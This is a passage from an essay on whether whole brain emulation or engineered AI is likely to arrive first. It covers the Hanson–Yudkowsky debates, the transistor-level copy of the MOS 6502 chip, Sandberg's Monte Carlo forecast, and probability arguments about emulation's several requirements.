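Insulin also differs from Tyler's cases in what a design has to satisfy. An engineer can describe what a dam or a water filter has to do in a few numbers, check a design against them, and ignore everything else about the beaver or the kidney. Insulin has to fit a particular receptor in the human body. That requirement is itself a biological detail, and in 1978 the natural molecule was the best available record of it. Similarly, people record a singer because they want that singer's own voice.

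Some of intelligence belongs in the same group as dams. The rules of chess define winning, and a program can win without playing like a person. Much paid work is harder to separate from human minds. A good butler has to know what words mean to the people who use them, what counts as rude, and what an employer probably meant. Humans partly define what a butler is for, whereas birds are only one solution to the problem of flight and do not define it.

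This is a real reason to doubt that flight is a fair sample, though it favors emulation less than it first seems to. Human expectations show up in what people write and do as well as in the wiring of their brains, so a machine that could learn them from writing and behavior would not need a brain scan.

### Whether minds have anything like lift

Hanson made his general objection to such arguments in a post of 19 November 2008, which concerned how to reason about future AI, not birds. He argued that no comparison is deep or shallow in itself, and that its usefulness depends on whether the shared features bear on the question. A hammer and a mask, for example, may have similar texture and color. That similarity is useless for estimating what it costs to carry the hammer around, but it is what one needs to decide whether the hammer would look good on a wall.

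By that standard, it proves little that airplanes and AI are both machines with abilities that animals had first. The comparison depends on a compact principle that accounts for most of the ability, and Hanson doubted that minds have one. He made his remark that some systems are just "a mass of details" in a comment on the post where Yudkowsky brought up lift. A city, his favorite comparison for a mind, has nothing corresponding to lift. If minds are like cities, a person could understand every general principle of thought and still have nearly all the work of building a mind left to do.

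Yudkowsky thought minds did have something like it. On 11 December 2008, in a post called "What I Think, If Not Why", he wrote that intelligence is mostly architecture and architecture is mostly deep insights. His example of a deep insight was the Bayesian network, a diagram of which things depend on which, with probabilities attached. He said he was listing his positions without defending them.

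Elsewhere he pointed to the flaws in human thinking as a sign that better designs exist. Hanson replied that you can see a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car. The flaws also don't show that a better design would be compact.

 

Yudkowsky and Hanson came closest to agreeing when they discussed babies. Yudkowsky asked whether a child grows up by feeding raw data into the right architecture. Hanson answered that a child also inherits information about which patterns to look for, and that adults direct its attention and tell it a lot. Yudkowsky said this was much like his picture of an AI, with less built in at the start. Both therefore thought a learner needs some guidance before it can learn. Hanson added that a few clean rules of inference would not get a machine far unless it also inherited much of what humanity has accumulated.

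Tyler disputes Hanson's comparison of brain emulation to moving a program to a new computer. Using an emulator to move a program is worthwhile because the program is complicated and the emulator is simple by comparison. Tyler argues that a brain's large-scale structure comes mostly from cells organizing themselves in response to their surroundings. Most of the complexity therefore lies in the cells' fine structure and the environment, and there is no clear division between hardware and software.

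The two parts of Tyler's point have opposite implications for emulation. If the cells hold much of the complexity, cell models will be hard to write and emulation will take longer. If the environment supplies much of it, an adult brain already contains the results and a scan would capture them, which is why Hanson wanted a scan. But a machine can also learn from the environment, and Tyler observes that a system can train very quickly when the data is on the internet.

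### What neural networks are on this comparison

A modern neural network consists of many simple units with adjustable connections. Training changes the connections a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on examples. The units loosely resemble neurons, but the network does not copy a brain, so it looks like the airplane in the story. However, its builders did not first work out a theory of intelligence.

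Yudkowsky's post of 7 December lists five ways people hoped to build AI without understanding it. One was to calculate how many operations a brain performs each second, raise the money for a computer that fast, and run the best available neural network algorithms on it. He did not concede that this one would eventually work, but it is the closest of the five to how engineered AI later advanced. Developers also needed enormous amounts of text and other data.

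One can defend the comparison by saying that networks have something like lift. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Shorty names size and training time as the key variables and notes that the largest network at the time was a thousandth the size of a human brain. Developers measured how errors fell as networks and training runs grew, and used the results to plan bigger ones.

The Wrights worked in a similar way. In 1901 they tested well over a hundred small model wings in a homemade wind tunnel and designed their next aircraft from the measurements. Mathematicians were only then developing the modern theory of why wings lift, and it played no part in the design. The Montgolfier brothers knew even less in 1783, when they flew a hot-air balloon believing that smoke held it up.

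The history of flight suggests that builders need a reliable way to measure whether a change helps, but it does not support Yudkowsky's stronger claim that they need a theory. Such a measure is enough to engineer a machine without copying an animal, which removes one reason for thinking that engineered AI had to wait for a string of deep insights. The parallel is imperfect because the Wrights measured the very thing they wanted, whereas AI developers mostly measure how well a network predicts its training data. They cannot tell from a falling error rate exactly which abilities the next network will have.

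Hanson's "mass of details" also remains. A large trained network contains billions of numbers or more that no person chose, and researchers can explain only some of what those numbers do. The training procedure is short enough to teach in a university course, but the resulting network is as untidy as anything Hanson had in mind. He was right that a capable mind needs a vast amount of content, but he did not expect a machine to learn most of it from human writing. The comparison with flight fails here, because an airplane does not have to learn anything from birds.

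## The case that copying a brain takes engineering, not insight

Emulation's proponents would copy a mind's knowledge from a brain that already has it. They argue that this, though slow and expensive, would consist of measuring, modeling small parts and computing, all of which people know how to improve.

Hanson (1994) gave an early version of the argument in *If Uploads Come First*. After nine years in AI research, he had the impression that designing intelligence might be one of the hardest design tasks people face. If so, computers could match the brain's processing power well before anyone knew how to program them to think like a person. He wondered whether the hardware of 1994 was already good enough to run a slow AI contract lawyer. In that case only the software was missing, and every human brain already contains a working example of it.

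Hanson proposed to study only small units of the brain, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, which interact in a limited number of ways. Scientists would need a "good enough" model of how each unit's state changes, and a way to take a brain apart and record its units and their connections. A computer running all the models together should then respond much as the brain would. He compared this to porting software, or moving it to a new machine, which requires the programmer to understand the language the program is written in. In a brain, the behavior of cells corresponds to that language.

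Sandberg and Bostrom made the same idea a working hypothesis of their 2008 report. In the notation of that report, a system's state $x$ changes by a rule $f$. Nobody could write down $f$ for a whole brain at once, but it may break up into small rules. If part $i$ is of kind $k(i)$ and receives signals from the parts in the set $N(i)$, then

$$x_i(t+1) = f_{k(i)}\big(x_i(t),\ \{x_j(t) : j \in N(i)\}\big)$$

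The scan has to supply each part's kind, connections and starting state. The cell models supply the rules $f_k$, one for each kind of part, including how connections change as the brain learns. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons but far fewer kinds of neuron. On this view, how much scientists have to understand depends on the number of kinds, and having more parts of each kind only adds to the scanning and computing.

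Bostrom concluded in *Superintelligence* that emulation needs no fundamental conceptual breakthrough. He and Sandberg wrote in 2008 that emulation was easier to forecast than AI because it had a well-defined goal that extensions of existing technology could probably reach, whereas nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success. Bostrom was fairly confident that emulation would not arrive within about fifteen years, because several technologies it needs did not exist. He thought it unlikely, but possible, that somebody would soon have the right idea for an AI.

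That makes it easier to predict when emulation will arrive, but it does not make emulation likely to arrive first. Suppose, to use invented figures, that emulation will take exactly forty years, and that each year there is a 3 percent chance of finding the last insight that engineered AI needs. The chance that the insight comes before emulation is $1 - 0.97^{40}$, or about 70 percent. With a 1 percent chance each year, it falls to about 33 percent. The year of the insight is unpredictable in both cases, but which is likely to come first depends on the yearly chance, and Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed on that.

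The contrast also weakened once neural networks gave engineered AI trend lines of its own.

### A chip copied from photographs

Hobbyists have carried out this kind of copying in full on a computer chip, the MOS 6502. This 1970s processor has 3,510 transistors, or tiny switches, and it or close variants of it ran the Apple II, the Commodore 64 and the Atari 2600 game console. According to *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World* (Cox, 2011), the original paper designs were long gone by the time Greg James, Barry Silverman and Brian Silverman set out to recover the circuit from the chips themselves.

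They stripped off the casing with sulfuric acid, photographed the bare chip through a microscope and traced the photographs to list every transistor and what it connects to. They write on their project's website, Visual6502, that opening and photographing a chip takes a day and fitting the 200 or so pictures together takes several more. James did the tracing in his spare time over four or five weeks. The simulation program took many months, but it then worked for other chips too. Cox reports that the team made only eight errors in mapping about 20,000 components and caught them all while tracing. James, Silverman and Silverman write in *Visualizing a classic CPU in action* that the model was correct as soon as they finished it.

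A team simulated the Atari console's processor and video chip, and together the two simulated chips ran the console's old games. The team imaged a dead specimen of each chip, traced its wiring, gave each part a rule and ran the whole simulation. These steps closely match those of the brain emulation plan, and they did not require anyone to know what any group of transistors was for.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used this copy to test the methods of brain research. They treated the chip as an animal and three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviors. They disabled transistors one at a time, looked for transistors whose activity tracked screen brightness, and searched for rhythms like those in brain recordings. Some transistors were essential to only one game, so a careless researcher might have concluded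 that certain transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*. But the transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which many programs use. Although Jonas and Kording had complete data on a perfect copy, their methods did not produce anything close to the account of a processor that engineering students learn.

This is good evidence that people can copy a machine without understanding it, but weaker evidence about brains, because the copyists could take several things for granted.

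Most importantly, the copyists knew what a transistor does. Jonas and Kording point out that its output follows from its inputs in a fixed and known way, while neurons are partly random and vastly more complex. The chip also has one physical type of transistor, whereas the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron and a similar variety of proteins at each synapse. The chip therefore needs only one rule $f$ in the formula above, and the copyists already had it. Their simulator could even treat every transistor as either on or off, because the designers had meant the chip to work that way.

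The people who copied the 6502 also did not have to recover any memories from the silicon, because the chip starts afresh whenever it is turned on and the games come on separate cartridges that can be read directly. A brain stores what it has learned in the same tissue that does the processing, so a scan has to recover both. A scan that missed the strengths of the synapses would lose what the brain had learned.

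The example therefore supports the step from known parts to a working whole, but not the assumption that scientists can understand the parts.

### Whether brains have separable signals

Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, thought that success with computers had misled Hanson. Lee responded in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* in January 2011, after Hanson had described his views on the podcast *EconTalk*. He objected first to the word "porting", because programmers who port software have to understand it in some detail. Hanson was describing emulation, and Lee argued that this works for computers because people design them to a written specification. A programmer writing an emulator can use the specification to tell which features to reproduce and which to ignore. The brain has no such specification, so a modeler has to guess which details matter, and some of the guesses will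 be wrong.

Lee expected the errors to grow as they do in a weather forecast. Something similar can happen in a chip. A reader of Cox's post remembered putting an early 6502 with one defective instruction into a friend's Commodore PET. The computer started, behaved more and more strangely, and crashed after several minutes.

One partial answer to this objection is Sandberg and Bostrom's point that a copy has to behave as the original might have, not as it would have. A weather model cannot predict whether it will rain on a particular day next year, but a good one produces believable summers and winters. Errors could still push a brain model into states no healthy brain enters, as they did the PET. But brains tolerate faults better than chips do. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors, nearly half the total, kept all three of Jonas and Kording's games from starting, while people lose neurons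 throughout life and keep functioning.

Hanson built his reply on this tolerance. In Overcoming Bias' *Signal Mappers Decouple*, he argued that evolution did design the brain, by selecting brains over millions of years for turning particular inputs into useful outputs. Any device that does this has far more physical detail than signal. A transistor, for example, contains an enormous number of atoms but passes on a single on or off. To work reliably, the device has to keep its signals separate from everything else going on inside it. Someone copying it can then find the signals, measure how each part turns incoming ones into outgoing ones, and ignore the rest. The weather has no such separation because nothing selected it for processing signals.

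As evidence, Hanson pointed out that people still function after a blow to the head, and that many can do their jobs on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with the chemicals neurons use to signal. He added that workers equivalent to people on mild drugs would be good enough for an em economy, so it does not need exact replicas.

A critic on the economics site Econlib (2012) called this kind of argument a trick. The critic argued that if everything counts as a signal processor, calling the mind one has no consequences, and a person could "upload" a rock in the same sense. The objection is fair against anyone who hopes to prove by definition that an em would be the same person as the original. It is less fair to Hanson's reply to Lee, which makes a claim that could be false, that selection for processing signals separates the signals from other physical detail.

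A reader of Overcoming Bias offered a case in which that claim fails. In the 1990s the researcher Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure a programmable chip to tell two tones apart. The circuit worked, but it had no clean digital layer and depended on stray electrical effects that an ordinary circuit diagram leaves out. Some of its cells had no normal connection to the rest, but the circuit failed without them.

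Thompson's circuit evolved on one chip under steady laboratory conditions, without selection against fragility. Brains had to work in many different bodies, through fevers, injuries and odd diets, so it is reasonable to expect more separation in them. But Thompson's result shows that the separation can't be assumed. Without it, some parts that seem irrelevant on a modeler's diagram would turn out to be necessary, as they did in Thompson's circuit.

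Hanson's evidence from drugs and head injuries is also weaker than it seems, because a brain that survives a disturbance might not survive losing some of its parts. A drunk brain still has all its machinery, including whatever regulates the cells and pulls their activity back toward normal. A modeler who leaves out some slow chemical process may be leaving out what makes the brain so tolerant.

Hanson's other example was the artificial ear, which 200,000 people then had. It does most of an ear's practical work without simulating its biology. In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, Lee answered that nobody makes an artificial ear by scanning a natural one. Engineers had known how to turn sound into electrical signals for more than a century, and they built a new device to do the ear's job. Lee is right, and this matters to the order of arrival because it makes the artificial ear an example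 of the engineered route.

Lee also made a new comparison, to protein folding. He wrote that biologists knew the components of proteins and a good deal about the forces between them, yet even the most powerful computers were unlikely to predict the folded shape of an arbitrary protein within our lifetimes. One of his readers objected that this confused the hardest possible case with the typical one. The reader had the stronger argument. In 2020 AlphaFold, a system from the AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of most proteins in a standard test about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them.

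AlphaFold's developers trained it on a large collection of known structures, though, and it does not simulate a protein's atoms as they move into place. Lee was wrong that the problem would stay out of reach, but the solution did not come from simulating the atoms.

### How slow a part-by-part copy would be

Even a correct copy can be too slow to be useful. When the Visual6502 team put its simulator on the web in 2010, the animated version ran at about one clock cycle per second, a million times slower than the real chip, according to NESdev Wiki's *6502*. A Python version ran at about 55 cycles per second. The programmer Michael Steil later rewrote the simulator in highly optimized code, and he reports in *perfect6502* that on a high-end 2020 processor it runs at one thirtieth of the speed of a 1 MHz chip, or roughly 33,000 cycles per second.

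Other programs run 6502 software without simulating the transistors. Programmers who know what each of the chip's instructions is supposed to do translate it into the instructions of a modern processor. The fastest of these programs reach the equivalent of one to fifteen billion cycles per second, 30,000 to 450,000 times faster than Steil's. That speedup comes from knowing how the chip works at a higher level. If an em had to wait for cheaper computers to close even the smaller of those gaps, it could take decades.

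In their exchange about "whole-bird emulation", Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether developers could close this kind of gap without such knowledge, by trimming a needlessly detailed first copy. The chip gives some idea of how far each was right. Steil's program is about 600 times faster than the Python version. Some of the speedup comes from faster computers, but much of it comes from better programming, and he did not have to give up any accuracy or know what the transistors were computing. So a wasteful first copy can leave room to reduce the computation by a few factors of ten.

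Removing transistors would have achieved much less. In Jonas and Kording's experiment, 1,565 of the 3,510 transistors could be removed one at a time without preventing any of the three games from starting. Removing all of them together, if that were possible, would cut the transistor count by about 45 percent and perhaps double the simulation's speed. The test was also lenient, because Jonas and Kording simulated only the start of each game. Their simulator was too slow for real play, so a transistor needed only ten minutes into a game would have looked dispensable.

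Besides deleting parts, brain modelers can replace a detailed cell model with a simpler one that gives nearly the same output, or calculate less often. But they would find it much harder than Steil to tell whether a shortcut had done harm. He could compare his program with the slower one cycle by cycle, and any difference would be a mistake. Two runs of the same em would differ anyway, so a developer would have to watch its behavior for signs of damage, and some damage, such as a failing long-term memory, would take weeks to show. If the em ran at a thousandth of human speed, testing whether a change had left it sane for one day would take almost three years.

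Some failures would be terrible as well as slow. Hanson himself expected that models that weren't quite good enough, for instance because they got the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong, would probably go mad or attempt suicide.

If cheap ems required an understanding of the brain's algorithms, emulation would have little chance of coming first, because anyone with that understanding could write the algorithms directly into a program and train it, without scanning anybody. This is roughly what Lee expected. In a comment under his second reply to Hanson, he wrote that if strong AI ever came, it would come from people working out how the brain functions at a high level and then building something similar with more conventional software. The case for emulation coming first therefore requires that copying a brain without understanding it be both possible and affordable.

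### The science inside the cell models

In 1994 Hanson argued that ordinary physics and the brain's stability guaranteed that good enough models of the brain's units could exist, though they might be hard to find. In 2011 he told Lee that scientists had fairly good models of some cell types and needed only to do the same for the rest. Asked by Scientific American how engineers could emulate something scientists cannot explain, he said that explanation is a matter of degree. Engineers would have to know how each cell type processes signals, but not why the cells together produce thought.

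This is less than a theory of mind, but much of the science is still unfinished. Jonas and Kording note that researchers lack the techniques to recover the input-output behavior of every neuron along with the wiring. Even a small group of cells can take decades to model. When young animals suckle, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of oxytocin, the hormone that makes the milk flow. Neuroscientists knew exactly what they were trying to reproduce, and the cells were unusually easy to study, but they had no model that produced the bursts from the properties of individual neurons until 2008. To build it, they had to recognize that the cells also release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that in the textbook account only receive signals.

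Nobody would call that an insight into intelligence, but it was not engineering in the argument's sense either, because nobody in 1980 could have used a trend line to predict when it would come. The argument divides the work into engineering, which people can schedule, and insight, which they cannot. Most of the work on cell models is ordinary scientific discovery, which fits neither category because it requires no grand theory but still cannot be scheduled.

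Proponents can fairly reply that many small discoveries are easier to plan for than one large one. Different laboratories can study different cell types at the same time, and each can check its model against recordings from real cells. If a brain needed models of 500 cell types and laboratories had finished 50, they would know roughly how much work remained. No one could measure progress that way toward the ten insights that Yudkowsky guessed at in 2011.

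It is hard to know when a model is complete. A neuron can respond to something that happened hours earlier, and an experiment lasting a few minutes would miss this. The modeler might not notice until the simulated cells were running together and the simulation went wrong. Knowing what the circuit is for would then help find the fault, so emulation may need some of the higher-level understanding it was supposed to avoid. The people who copied the 6502 microprocessor didn't have this problem because their map worked the first time.

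Machine learning could remove part of this burden. Researchers can train a model to reproduce a cell's recorded responses without discovering why the cell behaves as it does, much as AlphaFold's developers trained their model on known protein structures. That would turn a scientific problem back into one of collecting data, which researchers can schedule. It would also make emulation depend on advances in engineered AI.

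### Sandberg in 2026

Sandberg set out his technical case for emulation in 2008 and 2013. In January 2026 he debated the future of AI online with Yudkowsky and the transhumanists Max More and Natasha Vita-More. All four had been active in the 1990s and 2000s on the Extropians mailing list, where people argued about future technologies. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes a discussion of whether superhuman AI would kill everyone and what governments should do about it. Yudkowsky held that it would, while other participants stressed the danger of not building advanced AI and favored many imperfect safeguards over one perfect one.

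Mindplex reports no view from Sandberg on emulation, or on whether it could still arrive before engineered AI. The closest idea it reports from the debate is that people might be safer enhancing their own brains if they cannot make powerful AI share their aims. Yudkowsky was skeptical of that too.

His main complaint was that today's language models are black boxes that nobody can inspect well enough to know why they do what they do. In 2008 he had warned against building opaque minds, including neural networks and brain copies, and the neural networks arrived first. Mindplex's writer replied that people are black boxes too. That reply would suit an em better than a language model because, although nobody would understand an em's workings either, its developers could have known the original person for years.

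## Emulation needs several things at once

Even if Hanson and Sandberg are right that copying a brain takes only measurement, modeling and computing, researchers would still have to finish all three. A scan can't be run as an emulation without cell models, cell models can't reproduce a particular person without a scan of that person's connections, and both need a computer that can run them. Engineered AI may be less constrained, because if one approach stalls, another may work.

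Let $T_{scan}$, $T_{model}$ and $T_{compute}$ be the dates on which scanning, cell models and compute become good enough for a human brain. Emulation arrives on the latest of them:

$$T_{em} = \max(T_{scan},\ T_{model},\ T_{compute})$$

If any one of $r$ approaches would be enough for engineered AI, it arrives on the earliest of their dates:

$$T_{AI} = \min(T_1,\ \dots,\ T_r)$$

Emulation has to wait until the last of its requirements is met, whereas engineered AI needs only one of its approaches to succeed. Engineered AI therefore has an advantage even if none of its approaches is easier than any one of emulation's requirements.

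### Working out the odds

Assuming that every date is an independent draw from the same distribution shows the size of this effect alone. Only the order of the dates matters, so the distribution's shape makes no difference. With a single AI approach there are four dates, and emulation comes first only if AI's date is the last of the four, which has a 1 in 4 chance.

With three requirements for emulation and three approaches to AI, there are six dates, and emulation comes first only if its three dates are the earliest. There are 20 possible sets of three dates, all equally likely to be the earliest, so the chance is 1 in 20. In general, emulation with $n$ requirements arrives before all $r$ AI approaches with probability $1/\binom{n+r}{n}$.

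But engineered AI also needs several things, namely algorithms, data and compute. If there is only one approach to engineered AI and it needs all three, both routes have the same structure and the odds return to even. If there were three such approaches, each with its own three requirements, emulation would be one of four equally likely routes and would again have a 1 in 4 chance of arriving first.

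A more realistic assumption may be that any one of three algorithms would be enough for AI, but that all three need the same data and compute. Emulation's chance is then about 41 percent. The extra algorithms help AI only a little, because a lack of data or compute usually delays it anyway.

### Dates that move together

These odds assume independent dates, which is unrealistic because cheaper computing brings both technologies closer. Suppose instead that enough computing power for both arrives on the same date, and that AI otherwise needs only an algorithm. There are then four dates, for scanning, cell models, the algorithm and computing power. If computing power comes last, emulation and AI arrive together, which happens a quarter of the time. Emulation arrives first if the algorithm comes last, which happens another quarter of the time, and AI arrives first in the remaining half. Excluding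 ties, the odds in favor of AI fall from 3:1 to 2:1.

Emulation's requirements also share causes. A government that funded brain scanning would probably fund cell models too, and better scans would help researchers build those models. If all three requirements were always met at the same time, emulation would in effect have a single arrival date and an even chance of arriving before a single AI approach.

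*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that cell models will probably work well by the time anyone scans a human brain. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team could not go back for an important molecule it had missed. A sensible team would therefore test its scans and cell models on at least one whole mouse brain, and plausibly many, before starting on a human.

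However, this also means that some of the work cannot start until other work is finished, so emulation would arrive later than if all of it could be done at the same time.

The arrival dates of different AI approaches may also be correlated. Carboncopies, an organization that promotes emulation research, suggests that if building ever larger AI systems stops being cost-effective, further progress may depend on insights from the human brain. If every approach needed the same insight, having several would be no better than having one. Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, points out that better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would speed up brain-like AI as well as emulation. She was unsure whether a push for emulation could make emulation arrive first.

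*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, notes that AI might also speed up emulation. This would bring the two dates closer, but an emulation that had to wait for advanced AI would still come second. The LessWrong post estimates that even superintelligent AI would need roughly a year to produce an emulation, since it would still have to grow neurons, prepare tissue and test the results on mice.

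### Sandberg's simulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, put the formula for $T_{em}$ to work. A Monte Carlo model draws random values for whatever is uncertain, computes the outcome, and repeats this many times to see how the outcomes are spread. Sandberg assumed that emulation needs enough compute, a project that can afford it, a way to scan a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model. Each run of the model had five steps:

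1. It drew the level of detail that an emulation needs. The average was a detailed model of each cell's electrical activity, in line with the opinion at the 2007 workshop. The level of detail set the processing power required.
2. It drew a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with equal chances for each factor of ten.
3. It drew a future for computing power per dollar by fitting an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, to a random resample of historical data. $T_{compute}$ was the date when the budget could buy enough.
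4. It drew a date within the next 30 years for the start of serious work on scanning. Success came about a decade later, with a standard deviation of ten years. Sandberg based this on projects such as the sequencing of the human genome.
5. It drew a date for sufficient neuroscience, counted from the same start but with a standard deviation of 30 years.

The date of emulation was the latest of the three dates. Scanning and neuroscience share a start date, so the model already allows for some correlation between them.

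Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios. Later writers cite a median date of 2064, which comes from version 1.2 of the paper. Earlier versions used different computing data and had a median of 2059. An appendix to version 1.2 replaces the S-shaped curve with steady exponential growth.

| Computing trend | Median | Middle half of dates | Runs where compute came last | Runs with never enough compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
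| S-curve, older data (versions 1.0 and 1.1) | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 32% | 51% |
| S-curve, newer data (version 1.2) | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 56% | 20% |
| Exponential (appendix to version 1.2) | 2115 | 2101–2129 | most | none |

The dates describe only the runs in which emulation arrives. In the main version, 20 percent of runs never produce emulation, so the chance of emulation by 2064 across all runs is 40 percent, not 50. Sandberg warns against taking the 20 percent seriously as an estimate. He also left out the possibility that emulation is infeasible in principle, because he saw no way to quantify it.

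The result depends heavily on the computing trend. The exponential version changed only that trend, and the median moved by 51 years. The trend also affects which requirement is met last. With the older data, neuroscience was last in 51 percent of runs. With the newer data, its share fell to 35 percent and compute was most often last. Scanning was last in only 8 percent.

Hanson commented on an early version in *Computing Cost Floor Soon*. He applauded the effort but objected that, under the S-curve, the cost of computing would stop falling for good around 2040. He thought it wildly implausible that factories would never make computers cheaper than brains, which are far from optimized. He also objected that a fixed budget seemed to imply an end to economic growth.

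The exponential version gives much later dates, even though it has no such floor, because a single exponential mostly follows the slower long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000. Hanson may have been right that the S-curve was too pessimistic about the distant future, but its optimism about the next few decades had more effect on the median.

Sandberg kept the budget limits, which look too low now that AI attracts hundreds of billions of dollars. If the cost of compute halves every two years, a project with $100 billion could buy the necessary compute about 13 years before a project with $1 billion. Compute may also no longer be the requirement furthest from being met. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a moderately detailed human emulation would need a cluster close in capability to Colossus, a computing center that the AI company xAI has already built. If compute is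 settled, emulation has two requirements left, and on the simple calculation its chance of arriving before a single AI approach rises from 1 in 4 to 1 in 3.

The model estimates when the first emulation will run at human speed, whatever it costs. Sandberg estimates that an emulation starts to compete with human workers at roughly $1 million. When compute is the last requirement met, the first emulation costs between $1 million and $1 billion, so its price may still have to fall by up to a thousandfold before it can compete. When scanning or neuroscience comes last, computing may already be so cheap that $1 million buys many emulations at once. It buys at least several billion in the top quarter of these model runs and at least ten million billion in the top tenth, though Sandberg was unsure how plausible the most extreme runs are.

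Sandberg described the inputs as largely his own guesses and asked readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt". The model does not estimate when engineered AI will arrive, so it cannot be used to predict which would come first. Its median estimate falls near the end of the two-to-six-decade range that Hanson projected for emulation in 2008.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky expected engineered AI to come first, but he made a standard objection to arguments of this form, which estimate the chance of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of several stages. For example, in 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50 percent chance at each, and so about 2 percent overall. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a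 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at about 75 percent.

Yudkowsky called this the multiple-stage fallacy and identified three errors in it. People forget that each stage's probability should assume that all earlier stages have succeeded. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages makes anything look unlikely. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, adds that this makes even things that actually happen look unlikely.

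The objection applies to emulation because the chance of meeting all the requirements by some date is a product of probabilities. Suppose scanning, cell models and compute each have a 50 percent chance of being ready by 2060. Multiplying gives a 12.5 percent chance of having all three. But if someone has scanned a human brain by 2060, the project has been well funded and has probably tested its cell models on mice. The chance of adequate cell models might then be 75 percent, and the chance of enough compute, given both, 85 percent. The chance of having all three rises to about 32 percent. These figures are invented, but a change of that size is easy to produce.

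The calculation with dates has a similar weakness, because its answer depends on how finely one divides the work. Scanning involves preserving the brain, slicing it, imaging the slices and tracing the connections. Counting these steps separately gives emulation six requirements and lowers its chance of arriving before a single AI approach from 1 in 4 to 1 in 7, although nothing about emulation has changed. To be consistent, one has to give the smaller steps earlier dates. If scanning as a whole has a 50 percent chance of being ready by 2060, and its four steps are independent, each step needs an 84 percent chance, which is more than most people would think to assign.

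Finding a requirement that everyone had missed pushes back the expected date of emulation. In *Will We Hit a Wall?*, Alstott (2014) argues that most forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies emulation depends on, and that slow progress on any one of the others could delay it.

Yudkowsky's advice never to reason in stages seems too strong. His worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier stages and had left out alternative paths because he thought them much less likely. A commenter added that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. The three errors are avoidable, so the important question here is whether emulation has alternatives that the argument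 leaves out.

Emulation has some alternative methods. Researchers can image brain tissue with electron microscopes, or swell it in a gel and use ordinary light microscopes. To find the rules by which neurons change, they can experiment on cells in a dish or simulate molecules. If each of emulation's three requirements has two independent methods, its chance of arriving before one AI approach succeeds rises from 25 percent to about 46 percent, and its chance of beating three approaches rises from 5 percent to about 15 percent. The alternatives help a lot, but emulation still has to meet all three requirements.

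### Known trends and unknown insights

Emulation's proponents can still reply, as Sandberg and Bostrom did, that the arrival of emulation is easier to predict than that of engineered AI. Forecasts of engineered AI had a poor record. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts disagreed widely, and their predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed. The most common forecast was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Tyler, who opposes emulation, concedes that nobody knows how long engineered AI will take, though he thinks it is a much simpler task than emulation.

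The reply has some force, because the delay from needing several things depends on how uncertain their dates are. If three independent dates follow the same bell curve, the latest falls on average about 0.85 standard deviations after the mean. Suppose emulation has three such requirements, each with an expected date of 2060 and a standard deviation of five years. Emulation should then arrive around 2064, only four years later than if it had a single requirement. If a single AI approach also has an expected date of 2060, but a standard deviation of 30 years, emulation has a 44 percent chance of coming first.

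With three such AI approaches, though, the earliest should arrive around 2035, and emulation's chance of arriving first drops to about 9 percent. Emulation has to wait for the last of several things it needs, so uncertainty about when each will arrive pushes its expected date later. AI needs only one approach to succeed, so uncertainty makes its expected date earlier if there are several independent approaches.

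Emulation's dates are probably not so well known, either. Sandberg called neuroscience the hardest requirement to estimate. He argued that nobody can tell which past projects it resembles until the work is far along, when the comparison comes too late to help. Even for compute, which has the best trend line, the 90 percent interval in his main version spans 37 factors of ten for computing power per dollar in 2100.

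### What can replace what

Engineered AI also looks unlikely when someone lists its requirements. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten probabilities and estimated a 0.4 percent chance that AI would do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They gave 60 percent to the invention of suitable algorithms, 40 percent to a way for AI to learn faster than people do, and 16 percent to running costs below $25 an hour. The other steps were good, cheap robots, enough chips and power, and no derailment by regulation, AI's own caution, war, pandemic or depression.

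They anticipated the charge of a multiple-stage fallacy and answered that their steps were general enough to cover many kinds of AI, and that each probability was conditional on the earlier steps. For example, they assumed that a world close to such AI would build chip factories much faster than ours does and face a higher risk of war. Their target is far more demanding than Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, which a system can meet by excelling in a few areas.

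Because the steps are so general, eight of the ten also apply to emulation. Ems would need low running costs, chips, power and, for physical work, robots, and a war that cut off the supply of chips would delay both technologies. These shared steps are little help in predicting which will come first. The remaining requirements are algorithms and fast learning for AI, and scanning and cell models for emulation. Since each technology has two, counting requirements favors neither. The case for AI arriving first depends instead on the premise that one approach to AI can replace another, while emulation needs scanning, cell models and compute together.

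The history of AI supports the premise that AI needs only one of its approaches to succeed. Cyc's slow progress did not hold back neural networks. Hanson used that slow progress as evidence about AI in general, but it is weak evidence of when the fastest approach will succeed. The approaches were never fully independent, since all of them benefited from cheaper computers.

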